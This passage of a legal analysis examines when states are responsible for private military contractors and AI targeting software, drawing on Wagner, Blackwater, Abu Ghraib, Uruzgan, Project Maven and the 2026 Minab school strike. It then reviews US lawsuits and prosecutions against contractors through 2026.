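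The Commission called this "a narrow category", mainly because of the second condition, that the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. Permitting an activity as part of the general regulation of society is not enough, so an ordinary licence to run a security firm would not qualify. A right of self-defence that belongs to everyone would not qualify either (para. 7).

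It is less clear whether a contract alone is enough. The commentary gives the example of private security firms that a state contracts as prison guards and that exercise powers of detention and discipline under a judicial sentence or prison regulations (para. 2). Freeman and Ghahremani argue by analogy that Mali's contracts are evidence that it delegated public authority to Wagner, provided the contracts do not break Malian law.

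The prison example supports a somewhat narrower conclusion, because the firm gets its job from the contract but its power over prisoners from the sentence or the regulations. A contract is strong evidence of empowerment if a statute, regulation or decree allows the ministry to delegate the power in question. Without such a basis, the contract mainly proves that the government paid the firm. According to the *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* (2015), seventeen states adopted the Montreux Document in 2008 to restate existing obligations. The document similarly refers to companies formally authorised "by law or regulation".

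In the bus case, the families would need the contract, the law under which the ministry signed it and any rules on when Company B could use force. If the contract covered only "aviation support services" and had nothing about weapons, they would have to find another source for Company B's authority to fire.

The third condition excludes work outside the public role. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose conduct is the state's when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets (para. 5). Many military companies have both public and private clients, so the claimant may have to prove which client the company was working for at the time of the harm. If Company B guarded a mine for its owners in the morning and flew for the defence ministry in the afternoon, Article 5 could apply only to the afternoon's flights.

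### Which tasks are governmental

In 2001 the United Kingdom complained that there was no agreed definition of "governmental authority" and asked for guidance. James Crawford, the Commission's special rapporteur (the member in charge of the draft), replied in his *Fourth report on State responsibility* (2001) that no wording could solve the problem of applying the term, and left it to the commentary. The commentary lists several considerations: the content of the powers, how the state confers them, their purpose and how far the company is accountable to the government for using them. Beyond a certain limit, according to the commentary, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions (para. 6). Maddocks quotes a tribunal that found no common understanding in international law of what a governmental act is.

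The reference to history could weaken the rule over time. If a country has used private guards at its bases for 30 years, its government can argue that guarding bases is no longer governmental there. A state could then reduce its responsibility by outsourcing more functions sooner, which Article 5 was supposed to prevent. In 1998 Crawford told the Commission that governments wanted to stop privatisation from narrowing the rules of attribution. That aim suggests that courts should give more weight to the nature of the power than to who has recently exercised it.

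A convoy guard may be doing the same work as a guard on a bank's cash van, or may be doing the army's work. Maddocks counts protecting convoys in unsecured areas among the tasks that once belonged exclusively to armed forces, which favours attributing the guards' conduct to the state. But a guard who fires only when attacked may be relying on the same right of self-defence as anyone else. It seems more useful to look at what the guards are allowed to do to other people. If a regulation lets them close roads, search cars and shoot at drivers who come too close, they have powers that ordinary citizens lack. The question became pressing after employees of the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad, in September 2007. The international lawyer Nigel White credits the incident with drawing attention to private contractors around the world.

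Interrogating prisoners is easier to classify, since a prisoner is there only because a public authority is holding him. It is close to the Commission's example of prison guards, and the contractors who interrogated detainees at Abu Ghraib in Iraq were doing something that private people have no general right to do. A claimant would still have to show that national law gave the company a role in detention. If the detainee is a prisoner of war, the claimant could also rely on the Third Geneva Convention, which makes the detaining state responsible for his treatment whoever is individually at fault.

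Flying a camera drone is weak evidence that a contractor is exercising governmental authority, because farmers and pipeline companies do it too. The purpose of the flight matters more. Following a suspect's car for an army at war is probably governmental, especially if the company is acting under a law on intelligence gathering. The classification may make little difference to the people in the car, because if a soldier fires on them, the strike is the state's act under Article 4, whoever was flying the drone. Article 5 matters when the surveillance itself is the wrongful act, for instance because it violates privacy or another state's airspace.

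Maddocks describes Wagner's combat functions as clearly governmental, and it is hard to think of a private right to launch a missile strike. According to Dickinson, the US Air Force has said that contractors help with take-off and landing but do not pilot drones during the targeting part of a mission. If a company did carry out a strike, the dispute would probably be about its legal authority rather than whether the function was governmental.

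The first two conditions can conflict, because the more obviously a task belongs to the state, the more likely national law is to bar companies from doing it. American procurement rules, for example, forbid agencies to contract out "inherently governmental" functions, including the command of military forces. If a contractor took over such a function, the government could argue that its law had prohibited the delegation.

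A claimant might invoke Article 3, which prevents a state from using its own law to make a wrongful act lawful. This is only a partial answer, because Article 5 makes national law a condition of attribution, and the government would be disputing whether that condition was met rather than excusing a breach. A better argument is that the official who authorised the work was a state organ, and that his authorisation was an act of the state even if he exceeded his powers. A court might accept this as empowerment, but the commentary doesn't settle the point.

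### When the contractor disobeys

Article 7 attributes the conduct of a state organ or empowered company to the state even when the organ or company disobeys instructions, as long as it is acting in its official capacity. The rule generalizes the reasoning of a claims commission in 1929. Two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from a French citizen named Caire and, when they failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers and had used means that came with that status.

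The reason is partly practical. The Spanish government argued in 1898 that any other rule would end up authorising abuse, since it would usually be impossible to prove whether an official had acted on orders. It is just as hard to prove whether a company acted on orders when its instructions are classified.

The rule does not cover purely private conduct. In 1907 a Texas deputy constable assaulted a Mexican consul twice. A claims commission later treated the first assault as private and the second as official, although he had abused his office. The test is whether the person acted with apparent authority. The distinction matters less when abuses are systematic, because the state should have known about them and taken steps to prevent them (para. 8).

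If State A's law empowers Company B to carry out strikes and its rules forbid firing inside the city, a pilot who breaks the rules and hits the bus has still acted in his official role, so the strike is State A's act. State A might be responsible even if the pilot used the drone to kill someone over a private debt. The officers who shot Caire also had a private motive, and the pilot, like them, would be using a weapon he had only because of his position. State A could reply that nothing about the killing even appeared official.

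Article 7 does not help a claimant in the same way under Article 8. Disobedience doesn't remove the public status of a soldier or an empowered company. Under Article 8, however, the instruction or control itself connects the contractor to the state, so a contractor who ignores an instruction may have broken that connection. The claimant must then argue that the conduct was incidental to the mission or that the state still had effective control. Freeman and Ghahremani apply Article 7 to all of a company's conduct once any sufficient link with a state exists, but this is broader than the text allows.

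An alleged incident in Mali in 2023 shows why the choice of route matters. Wagner fighters in Diallassagou were preparing to execute about 30 men against the instructions of Malian army leaders, and stopped only when the defence minister intervened. Freeman and Ghahremani treat this as the type of effective control that supports attribution to Mali. It could also support the opposite conclusion, since the fighters had been ready to ignore the officers beside them. If they had killed the men, Mali could have cited their defiance as evidence that it lacked control. That defence would have failed under Article 5 if Malian law had empowered Wagner to fight, because Article 7 attributes the conduct of empowered entities to the state even when they disobey instructions.

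### Conduct that a state adopts later

Article 11 can make private conduct a state's act after the event. The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The continuing occupation and the detention of the hostages became acts of Iran when Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied.

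The state must clearly and unequivocally acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, in words or through its actions. Approval alone is normally not enough. The state can also adopt only part of the conduct (paras. 6, 8 and 9). If a minister says after the bus strike that the government welcomes the death of terrorists, he has only expressed support. An announcement that "we" carried out the strike would probably acknowledge and adopt it, even if the minister insists that it was lawful.

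This makes early statements important, because a government may claim a successful strike before anyone knows who died. If it later retracts the claim, a court would have to decide whether the first statement was clear enough to count as adoption. The Commission saw good reason to apply a state's unqualified acceptance retroactively (para. 4), so the adoption could cover the strike itself as well as what the government did afterwards.

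Wagner's history shows the limits of relying on adoption. In June 2023, after the group's mutiny, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had paid it more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion. His statement is evidence of funding, not of Russia accepting any particular killing as its own. Freeman and Ghahremani find that Russia had adopted some of Wagner's conduct in Ukraine but none in Mali. Mali took credit for counter-terrorism operations that its army had carried out with Wagner, but its foreign minister told the United Nations that no other foreign force was involved in field operations. A claimant could try to argue that Mali adopted Wagner's conduct by taking credit for the operations, but the minister's statement makes it difficult to call the adoption unequivocal.

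### Whether the rule rewards informality

Wagner is also the standard example of how Article 5 can fail. It fought for Russian interests in Syria, Ukraine and Libya, where it allegedly laid mines and booby traps in civilian areas. Maddocks concludes that Wagner was doing the work of an army, but that Article 5 did not apply because Russian law neither authorised nor recognised such companies. She also doubts there was enough evidence that Russia controlled the group's tactical decisions. On her account, Russia could use Wagner in place of its armed forces and still avoid responsibility for the group's abuses.

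The objection to this test is that it gives governments the wrong incentive. A state that passes a law defining military companies' powers becomes responsible for their conduct, even when they disobey, while a state that bans them on paper but uses them anyway may not be. Maddocks proposes removing the words "by law" from the test, so that any form of state authorisation could count. A court could then consider Wagner's close ties to Russian military intelligence and its role in Moscow's strategy, although either alone might not be enough. She argues that the change would also encourage governments to supervise their proxies.

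Japan had asked for much the same change in April 2001, arguing that the articles should not overestimate the influence of internal law. Crawford answered that Article 5 has to be read together with the provisions that became Articles 8 and 9. Informal arrangements were supposed to fall under those provisions, mainly the one on instructions, direction and control. That answer works when a government gives a proxy specific orders, but it works badly when the government asks the proxy to fight a war and leaves the details to the proxy's commanders, because there may be neither a law to satisfy Article 5 nor enough control to satisfy Article 8.

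A more serious reply is that Maddocks's change would apply very broadly. She would apply it to Turkey's use of militias in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, and to Hezbollah and other groups that pursue Iran's goals. A state could be responsible for almost everything such a group did in its public role, because control would be irrelevant and Article 7 would cover disobedience. Removing the words "by law" from Article 5 could extend responsibility even further than the overall control test that the International Court rejected in 2007, at least for groups that fight on a state's behalf.

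Her proposal applies only where the state has handed over one of its own functions, so giving money and weapons to a group fighting its own war would not be enough. A looser reading also has some judicial support. In the Nicaragua case, Judge Roberto Ago, a former special rapporteur of the Commission, thought that the operatives whom the CIA hired to attack ports were people whom the United States had empowered to exercise governmental authority, even though their covert programme was very different from a prison contract. The majority, however, relied on the agents' instructions and their part in the operations, and Ago's view appeared only in his separate opinion.

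*Attribution in International Law* (2024) argues that the 2001 rules are underinclusive and beginning to look outdated, since outsourcing can reduce a state's control and therefore its potential responsibility. But Article 5 still contains the words "by the law of that State", which the Commission kept after a government asked it to remove them. A court that ignored those words would be changing the rule. It could more easily read "law" broadly, to include regulations, decrees and contracts that officials sign under a statutory power.

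That reading would still leave Wagner's work for Russia outside Article 5 unless someone found a decree or order authorising it. But it would cover many ordinary contractors, because most governments hire them through a ministry with the legal power to do so. A government that wanted to take Russia's position would have to argue that its own ministry had no authority to hire the company.

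## Contractors who advise while soldiers fire, from drone crews to targeting software

Many contractors who help choose targets never fire anything. They watch video, label what they see or supply software that proposes targets, and a soldier then decides whether to shoot. Suppose a Company B analyst had picked out the bus and an air force officer had launched the missile. The families would not need to prove that State A controlled the company, because the officer is a state organ and the strike is therefore State A's act under Article 4.

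The families would still have to prove a breach, and the company's role affects whether they can. Lawyers generally judge an attack by the information reasonably available to the people who planned and ordered it. If the analyst told the officer that the bus was full of fighters, the officer may have made an honest mistake. State A could then accept that the strike was its own but deny that it broke the law.

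### Private analysts in drone crews

A drone needs more people than a plane with a pilot on board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, while an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 per mission. Laura Dickinson, in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, puts the figure at up to 350 for a 24-hour patrol by a Predator or the newer Reaper, many of them contractors. The two figures may not count the same people, but both explain why a military short of staff turned to companies.

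Contractors maintain the drones and have reportedly loaded weapons onto them, but they matter most to targeting when they analyse the video. The American company SAIC said in a job advertisement that 450 of its employees were analysing battlefield video for the Air Force Special Operations Command and other units. Dickinson observes that contractors often become the experts on what a drone is showing, and can recognise patterns on the ground more easily than the soldiers they work with. Their analysis can therefore come close to a targeting decision. She cites a 2013 Washington Post report suggesting that a contractor watching live footage had in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target.

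The US military says that someone in uniform always makes the targeting decisions. An Air Force spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that a member of the military must review any contractor analysis that contributes to targeting. Lieutenant Colonel Duane Thompson, a senior Air Force lawyer, had taken a stricter view in 2008. He thought civilians could help with intelligence and planning, but that anyone who relays a target's identity to the person about to fire should be in uniform.

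Dickinson doubts that such lines preserve accountability. She argues that privatisation and autonomy each divide a decision among more people, and that together they damage accountability more than the sum of their separate effects. Privatisation moves some of those people outside the chain of command. An official who supervises a large contract probably lacks the authority over an individual analyst that a commander has over a soldier, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict the official for what the analyst did. Autonomy removes the person who pulled the trigger, and a commander's guilt normally depends on that person's crime. The people who remain may each know only their own task. Dickinson contrasts them with Nazi officials who deliberately avoided learning what their paperwork was for, whereas a contractor who services a drone's camera may really not know what the work is for.

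She illustrates this with the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radar and dives into it. If one killed a disproportionate number of civilians, a prosecutor could look at many people, each of whom could plausibly blame the others: the operator who might have overridden it, the local commander, the officials who set the policy, the people who wrote the targeting criteria, the engineers who turned those criteria into software, and whoever supplied the intelligence.

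Dickinson limits this argument to individual criminal responsibility, and it is much weaker against a state. A court deciding whether a state broke its duty to take precautions does not need to find one guilty person, because it can consider the conduct of all the state's personnel together. If one officer wrote careless criteria, another skipped a check and a third fired too soon, all three errors are attributable to the state. Only the contractor's error might not be, unless the claimant can attribute it to the state under Article 5 or Article 8.

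### What the contractor saw in Uruzgan

An American strike in Afghanistan shows how this division of work operated. Early on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone was following vehicles in Uruzgan province, near a small American special forces unit. The unit's commander believed insurgents were coming to attack it. Aircraft then fired on three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

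Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, was surprised to learn that the "primary screener" of the drone's video had been a civilian. She worked for SAIC at an air base in Florida, where she oversaw six enlisted analysts. She summarized what they saw in chat reports to the drone's pilot in Nevada, who passed information to the troops in Afghanistan. She had no direct contact with the captain who ordered the strike.

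*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay that examines the inquiry's file, records that the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle at 5:36 a.m. and two children two minutes later. The drone crew reacted with disbelief. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles, and asked why they had not written "possible child". He then radioed the ground unit's air controller that there were two "possible children".

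The screener later weakened her report by changing "children" to "adolescents". She told McHale that she made the change after judging them to be between 7 and 13 years old, although a seven-year-old is not an adolescent. When the crew received a message about an adolescent, one of them answered that teenagers can fight. But another of her reports, according to the Los Angeles Times, suggested that the danger was receding, because the convoy had left the road and stopped approaching the American unit.

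McHale blamed the drone crew's inaccurate reporting and the command posts that failed to analyse the situation. The crew had mentioned possible children but led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Four officers received reprimands and two junior officers received admonishments. The Army's special operations command had suggested that a contractor might avoid a definite call for fear of liability or losing the contract. McHale accepted that a company has its own interests but found nothing the screeners did or failed to do that made the outcome worse.

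In Uruzgan, the contractor's team raised the alarm, and the uniformed personnel who were supposed to review its work played it down. This makes a claim against the United States easier than if the private analyst had been at fault. American personnel had the warning before the attack, so the government could hardly argue that nobody could have known.

The case would be harder if the screener had seen the children and kept quiet, because the officers might then have acted reasonably on the information they had. A claimant could try to attribute the screener's silence to the state, but would have to prove control or empowerment by law, which is difficult. It would probably be easier to argue that the military had set up a poor system for checking who was in the vehicles. The state has the duty to verify a target, and its own officials decided how many analysts to use, what they had to report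 and who would read it.

### Project Maven and the count in Somalia

Software can now do much of the screeners' work. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, trains algorithms to detect people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and other images. Palantir, an American data company, supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines the results with other intelligence on one screen. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Google was the first main technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

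The main benefit of targeting software is speed. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the admiral who then ran the agency responsible for Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. He also said a 20-person team using Maven and Palantir's system had outperformed the cell of about 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those figures describe only output, and a team that small has far less time to question each target.

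Maven contributed to strikes years before the public knew. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Because the commander made the decision to attack, it was an act of the United States, even though software had found the vehicle.

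Shabibi's study for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, tried to find out whether such systems had made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians. It compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results:

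| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase was due to more strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The remaining 19 or so deaths reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike.

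The study cannot show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military increased its use of private contractors. Any of these could have increased civilian deaths even without software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used it with those that did not. The study also lacks a comparison country.

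The figures support a narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence from Somalia that AI made targeting safer. Asked about the findings, Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures. The period studied began before Google left Maven and ended after, so even a proven fault in the early software might not have been Palantir's.

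A later case shows how hard it can be to establish whether the software had any role. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped identify targets. One strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it to target this strike, and then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had assisted it.

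That answer would hardly weaken a claim against the United States, which has admitted that it killed him. A claim against the software's supplier could fail at the start, because the family would have to show that the software was connected to his death.

### The school in Minab

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against the country, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that relays a Bloomberg investigation.

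An American strike hit the school, but the Pentagon has not published an explanation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators began interviewing service members after an inquiry opened in March. In July, three sources told CNN that military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that is standard after such a strike, according to Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings that month. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

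The account of what went wrong therefore comes from the press. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, names Maven as the AI system in Bloomberg's account. The newsletter's headline goes further than the officials did, since AI was one of several causes they listed and nobody has said publicly how much it mattered.

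Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Maven system in use against Iran also ran Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

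Both companies could be right even if the software contributed. If an old database listed the school as a military building, the software might have worked as designed and still recommended the school as a target. Whether that counts as a fault depends on whether Palantir had committed to flagging old data, which only the contract and technical records could show. Amodei's answer is also plausible, because Anthropic supplied a component of another company's product, and the military using that product keeps its targeting records secret.

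None of this affects attribution. American forces fired the missiles, so the strike was an act of the United States whichever program produced the target. The dispute would be over precautions, and most of the failures on Bloomberg's list would help a claimant. Officials decided to cut the staff. Military personnel decided whether to look at a recent image and how far to trust the software, so if the government pleaded overreliance on AI, it would be describing a choice its own people made.

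### Whether a person would notice the mistake

Amodei's point about the final human decision is the usual reassurance about targeting software. Its value depends on how often the human notices when the software is wrong. (Whether a purely nominal approval counts as human conduct at all is a separate legal question.)

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone task to test how far people defer to AI advice. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then said from memory which category one of the images belonged to and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their minds. In two experiments with more than 500 people in total, participants reversed their decision more than half the time when the robot disagreed. Their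 accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first choices to about 50 per cent on their final ones.

The participants were students and people recruited online, and none of them faced a real target, so we can't infer from the percentages how often a trained officer would defer. But the task was probably easier than real targeting in one respect, because participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's. An officer who starts with a list from Maven may never form an independent view to defend.

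Experience with AI may help officers judge its advice, though not steadily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI.

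Practice in Gaza suggests that time matters as much as training. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, a system that at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The Uruzgan crew made the opposite mistake by disputing correct advice because it contradicted what they already believed. An approval step is therefore good evidence of precautions only if the reviewer has time, separate information and a real record of refusing approval.

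This weakens the defence of honest mistake. An officer may reasonably trust a system the first time it errs, but a government that has read such studies, or has its own error rates, knows that officers will sometimes approve bad targets. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, argue that the people who operate these systems must address the systems' limits to comply with the law, because those limits are readily foreseeable. On that view, a claimant could criticise the decision to field the system with a 20-second review, even if the officer on duty followed every instruction.

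### Why it is easier to hold the state responsible

A state can answer for a mistake even when no individual does. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against blaming the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had relied on another agency's information. The aircrew and leaders could have offered the same defenses if the CIA had bought the target from a company.

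The state's position differs because the relevant duties are its own. As Sari and Evans put it, people who delegate tasks to machines do not delegate their duty to respect the law of armed conflict. The state must ensure that the results it acts on are lawful, even when it cannot see how a program reached them. A company has no matching obligation to ensure that the products it brings to market comply with that law. The families would have to find another basis for suing it, such as negligence, and prove what its analyst or software contributed.

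A claim against an individual is even harder to prove because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge. The officer who fired may have believed the recommendation, and the engineer may never have heard of the town. A claim that the state took too few precautions does not depend on what either of them knew.

The claim against the state is simpler only because a soldier, rather than a company, launched the strike. Even then, victims with a sound legal case may receive very little. Al-Rawi's family have the military's admission and a letter signed by the head of the US Air Force, but his brother says they have received no compensation.

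## Lawsuits and prosecutions against contractors, 2004 to 2026

Families like al-Rawi's can rarely sue the state that killed their relative. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, that a country's courts usually cannot hear claims about another country's military acts, even claims about war crimes. A family could reach the International Court only if its own government brought the case. American law lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs by its employees, but not for wrongs that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime.

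Victims tend to sue the contractor rather than the state, because a company does not share a state's immunity merely by working for it. The company also has assets, insurance and a registered office, often in a country with reliable courts. The United States has the longest record of such cases, largely because it hired so many contractors for Iraq and Afghanistan.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict and its reversal

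Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, became public in April 2004, and former detainees began suing contractors within months. According to *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), a March ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, the government hired CACI, a Virginia company, because the military was short of interrogators. A Department of the Interior official in Arizona issued the contract. The agreements and organisation charts all placed CACI's interrogators under military command, but in practice there was a "command vacuum", in which the military did not adequately supervise the interrogators and the interrogators told military police how to treat prisoners.

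Suhail Al Shimari and three other Iraqis sued CACI in 2008. The three whose claims reached a jury described sexual assault, forced nudity, attacks by dogs and threats to their families. According to Fortune (2024), they argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning, but did not allege that the interrogators had inflicted the abuse themselves. One former military policeman testified that interrogators had told the guards to strip detainees to get them to talk. An Army general testified that a CACI employee had given directions while a sergeant used a dog to frighten a prisoner. CACI blamed the abuse on a group of military police and said that people had wrongly associated the company with it for nearly two decades.

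The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict. In November a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all.

By then the case depended entirely on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain breaches of international law, because the plaintiffs had dropped their ordinary claims, such as assault and battery. In 2004 the Supreme Court had said the statute could support a few modern claims if the international rule behind them was as widely accepted and as clearly defined as the 18th-century ban on piracy. In March 2026 two of the three appeal judges held that conspiracy to torture met that standard and upheld the verdict.

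Three months later the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, a case about a technology company's alleged help with repression in China. The Court held that courts may not create new claims under the statute, which leaves at most the three offences that lawyers recognised in the 18th century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) reports that the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs then compared CACI to pirates, arguing that the company had pursued profit through cruelty, without a sovereign's authority and in a place beyond any foreign sovereign's jurisdiction.

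The argument failed when the appeals court, in its second *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), withdrew its March opinion on 28 August and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. One judge added that piracy means robbery on the high seas. The court did not revisit the evidence of what had happened in the prison. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the men could in principle sue again on another basis, but a claim about events in 2003 would probably be too late. One plaintiff called their 18-year pursuit of accountability "a big thing", according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026).

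Canada's law has moved in the opposite direction. In 2020 its Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers to sue the Canadian mining company Nevsun for breaches of customary international law, including forced labour at a mine in Eritrea. The parties settled that year, so no court decided whether the company was liable.

### Prosecutions and the Nisour Square pardons

American military courts convicted 11 soldiers over Abu Ghraib, but prosecutors never charged an employee of the contractor CACI. Prosecutors have occasionally won convictions against contractors in other cases. In 2006 a jury found David Passaro, a CIA contractor, guilty of assaulting an Afghan prisoner who later died.

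The most important prosecution was of Blackwater guards for the fatal shootings in Nisour Square in 2007. An order by the occupation authorities had given contractors immunity in Iraqi courts, so only the United States could realistically try the guards. Prosecutors relied on a law that covered contractors who supported the Defense Department's mission abroad. The guards argued that the law did not apply to them because they worked for the State Department, protecting American diplomats, but an appeals court rejected that argument in 2017.

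In 2009 a judge threw out the charges because prosecutors had used statements the guards had made to State Department investigators under a promise of immunity. An appeals court revived the case in 2011. In 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. The appeals court ordered a new trial for the guard convicted of murder and shorter sentences for the other three. A jury convicted him of murder again in 2018, and he received a life sentence. On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four.

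A pardon removes the punishment for a crime but does not prevent victims from suing, and Blackwater had already settled civil claims over the shootings. A successful prosecution may still lead to little punishment if the client's head of state issues a pardon. The case would also have been much harder to prosecute if software had chosen the targets, because the murder conviction depended on proof that one man had deliberately fired the first shots at a driver who posed no threat.

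### What the company must prove

American law gives contractors additional defences based on their work for the government. Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 narrowed these defences.

The oldest defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable, because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the contractor had stayed within that authority. A company has to satisfy both conditions. The Fourth Circuit later held, in a case about military waste-burning, that staying within the general subject of the contract is not enough. CACI tried to use the defence and failed in March 2026, because it never argued that the government had authorised the specific abuse.

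In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court had to decide what kind of protection *Yearsley* gives. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado for the federal government. Detainees had to clean the common areas without pay and risked up to 72 hours in solitary confinement if they refused. For other work they earned $1 a day. The trial judge found that GEO had developed these policies itself and that its contract did not require them. GEO wanted to appeal before trial, arguing that it shared the government's immunity.

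The justices refused to allow an immediate appeal. In the opinion that FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan explained that immunity is a right not to stand trial, whatever the defendant did, whereas *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully. *Yearsley* is therefore a defence to liability, and a contractor whose defence is rejected before trial must wait until the case ends to appeal. Mann (2026), in *Court rejects ICE contractor’s right to immediate appeal*, doubted that the ruling would greatly change when parties can appeal, but noted that it cleared the way for litigation over this centre and others. The ruling helps victims because a contractor that can appeal before trial can delay a case for years.

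The second defence protects manufacturers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract had required that design. The Supreme Court set three conditions for blocking such a claim: the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers. The defence generally fails if the product was a standard model or the specifications did not address the alleged defect. For example, the Court said that if the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

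The third defence, based on combat, used to be much broader. The law that allows suits against the federal government excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. The text of the exclusion does not cover contractors, but in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), another Abu Ghraib case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that its purpose applied to them too. If a company was integrated into combat activities over which the military kept command authority, nobody could sue it for what it did in those activities. The company did not have to show that the military had ordered or even permitted the abuse. CACI, which was also a defendant in that case, won.

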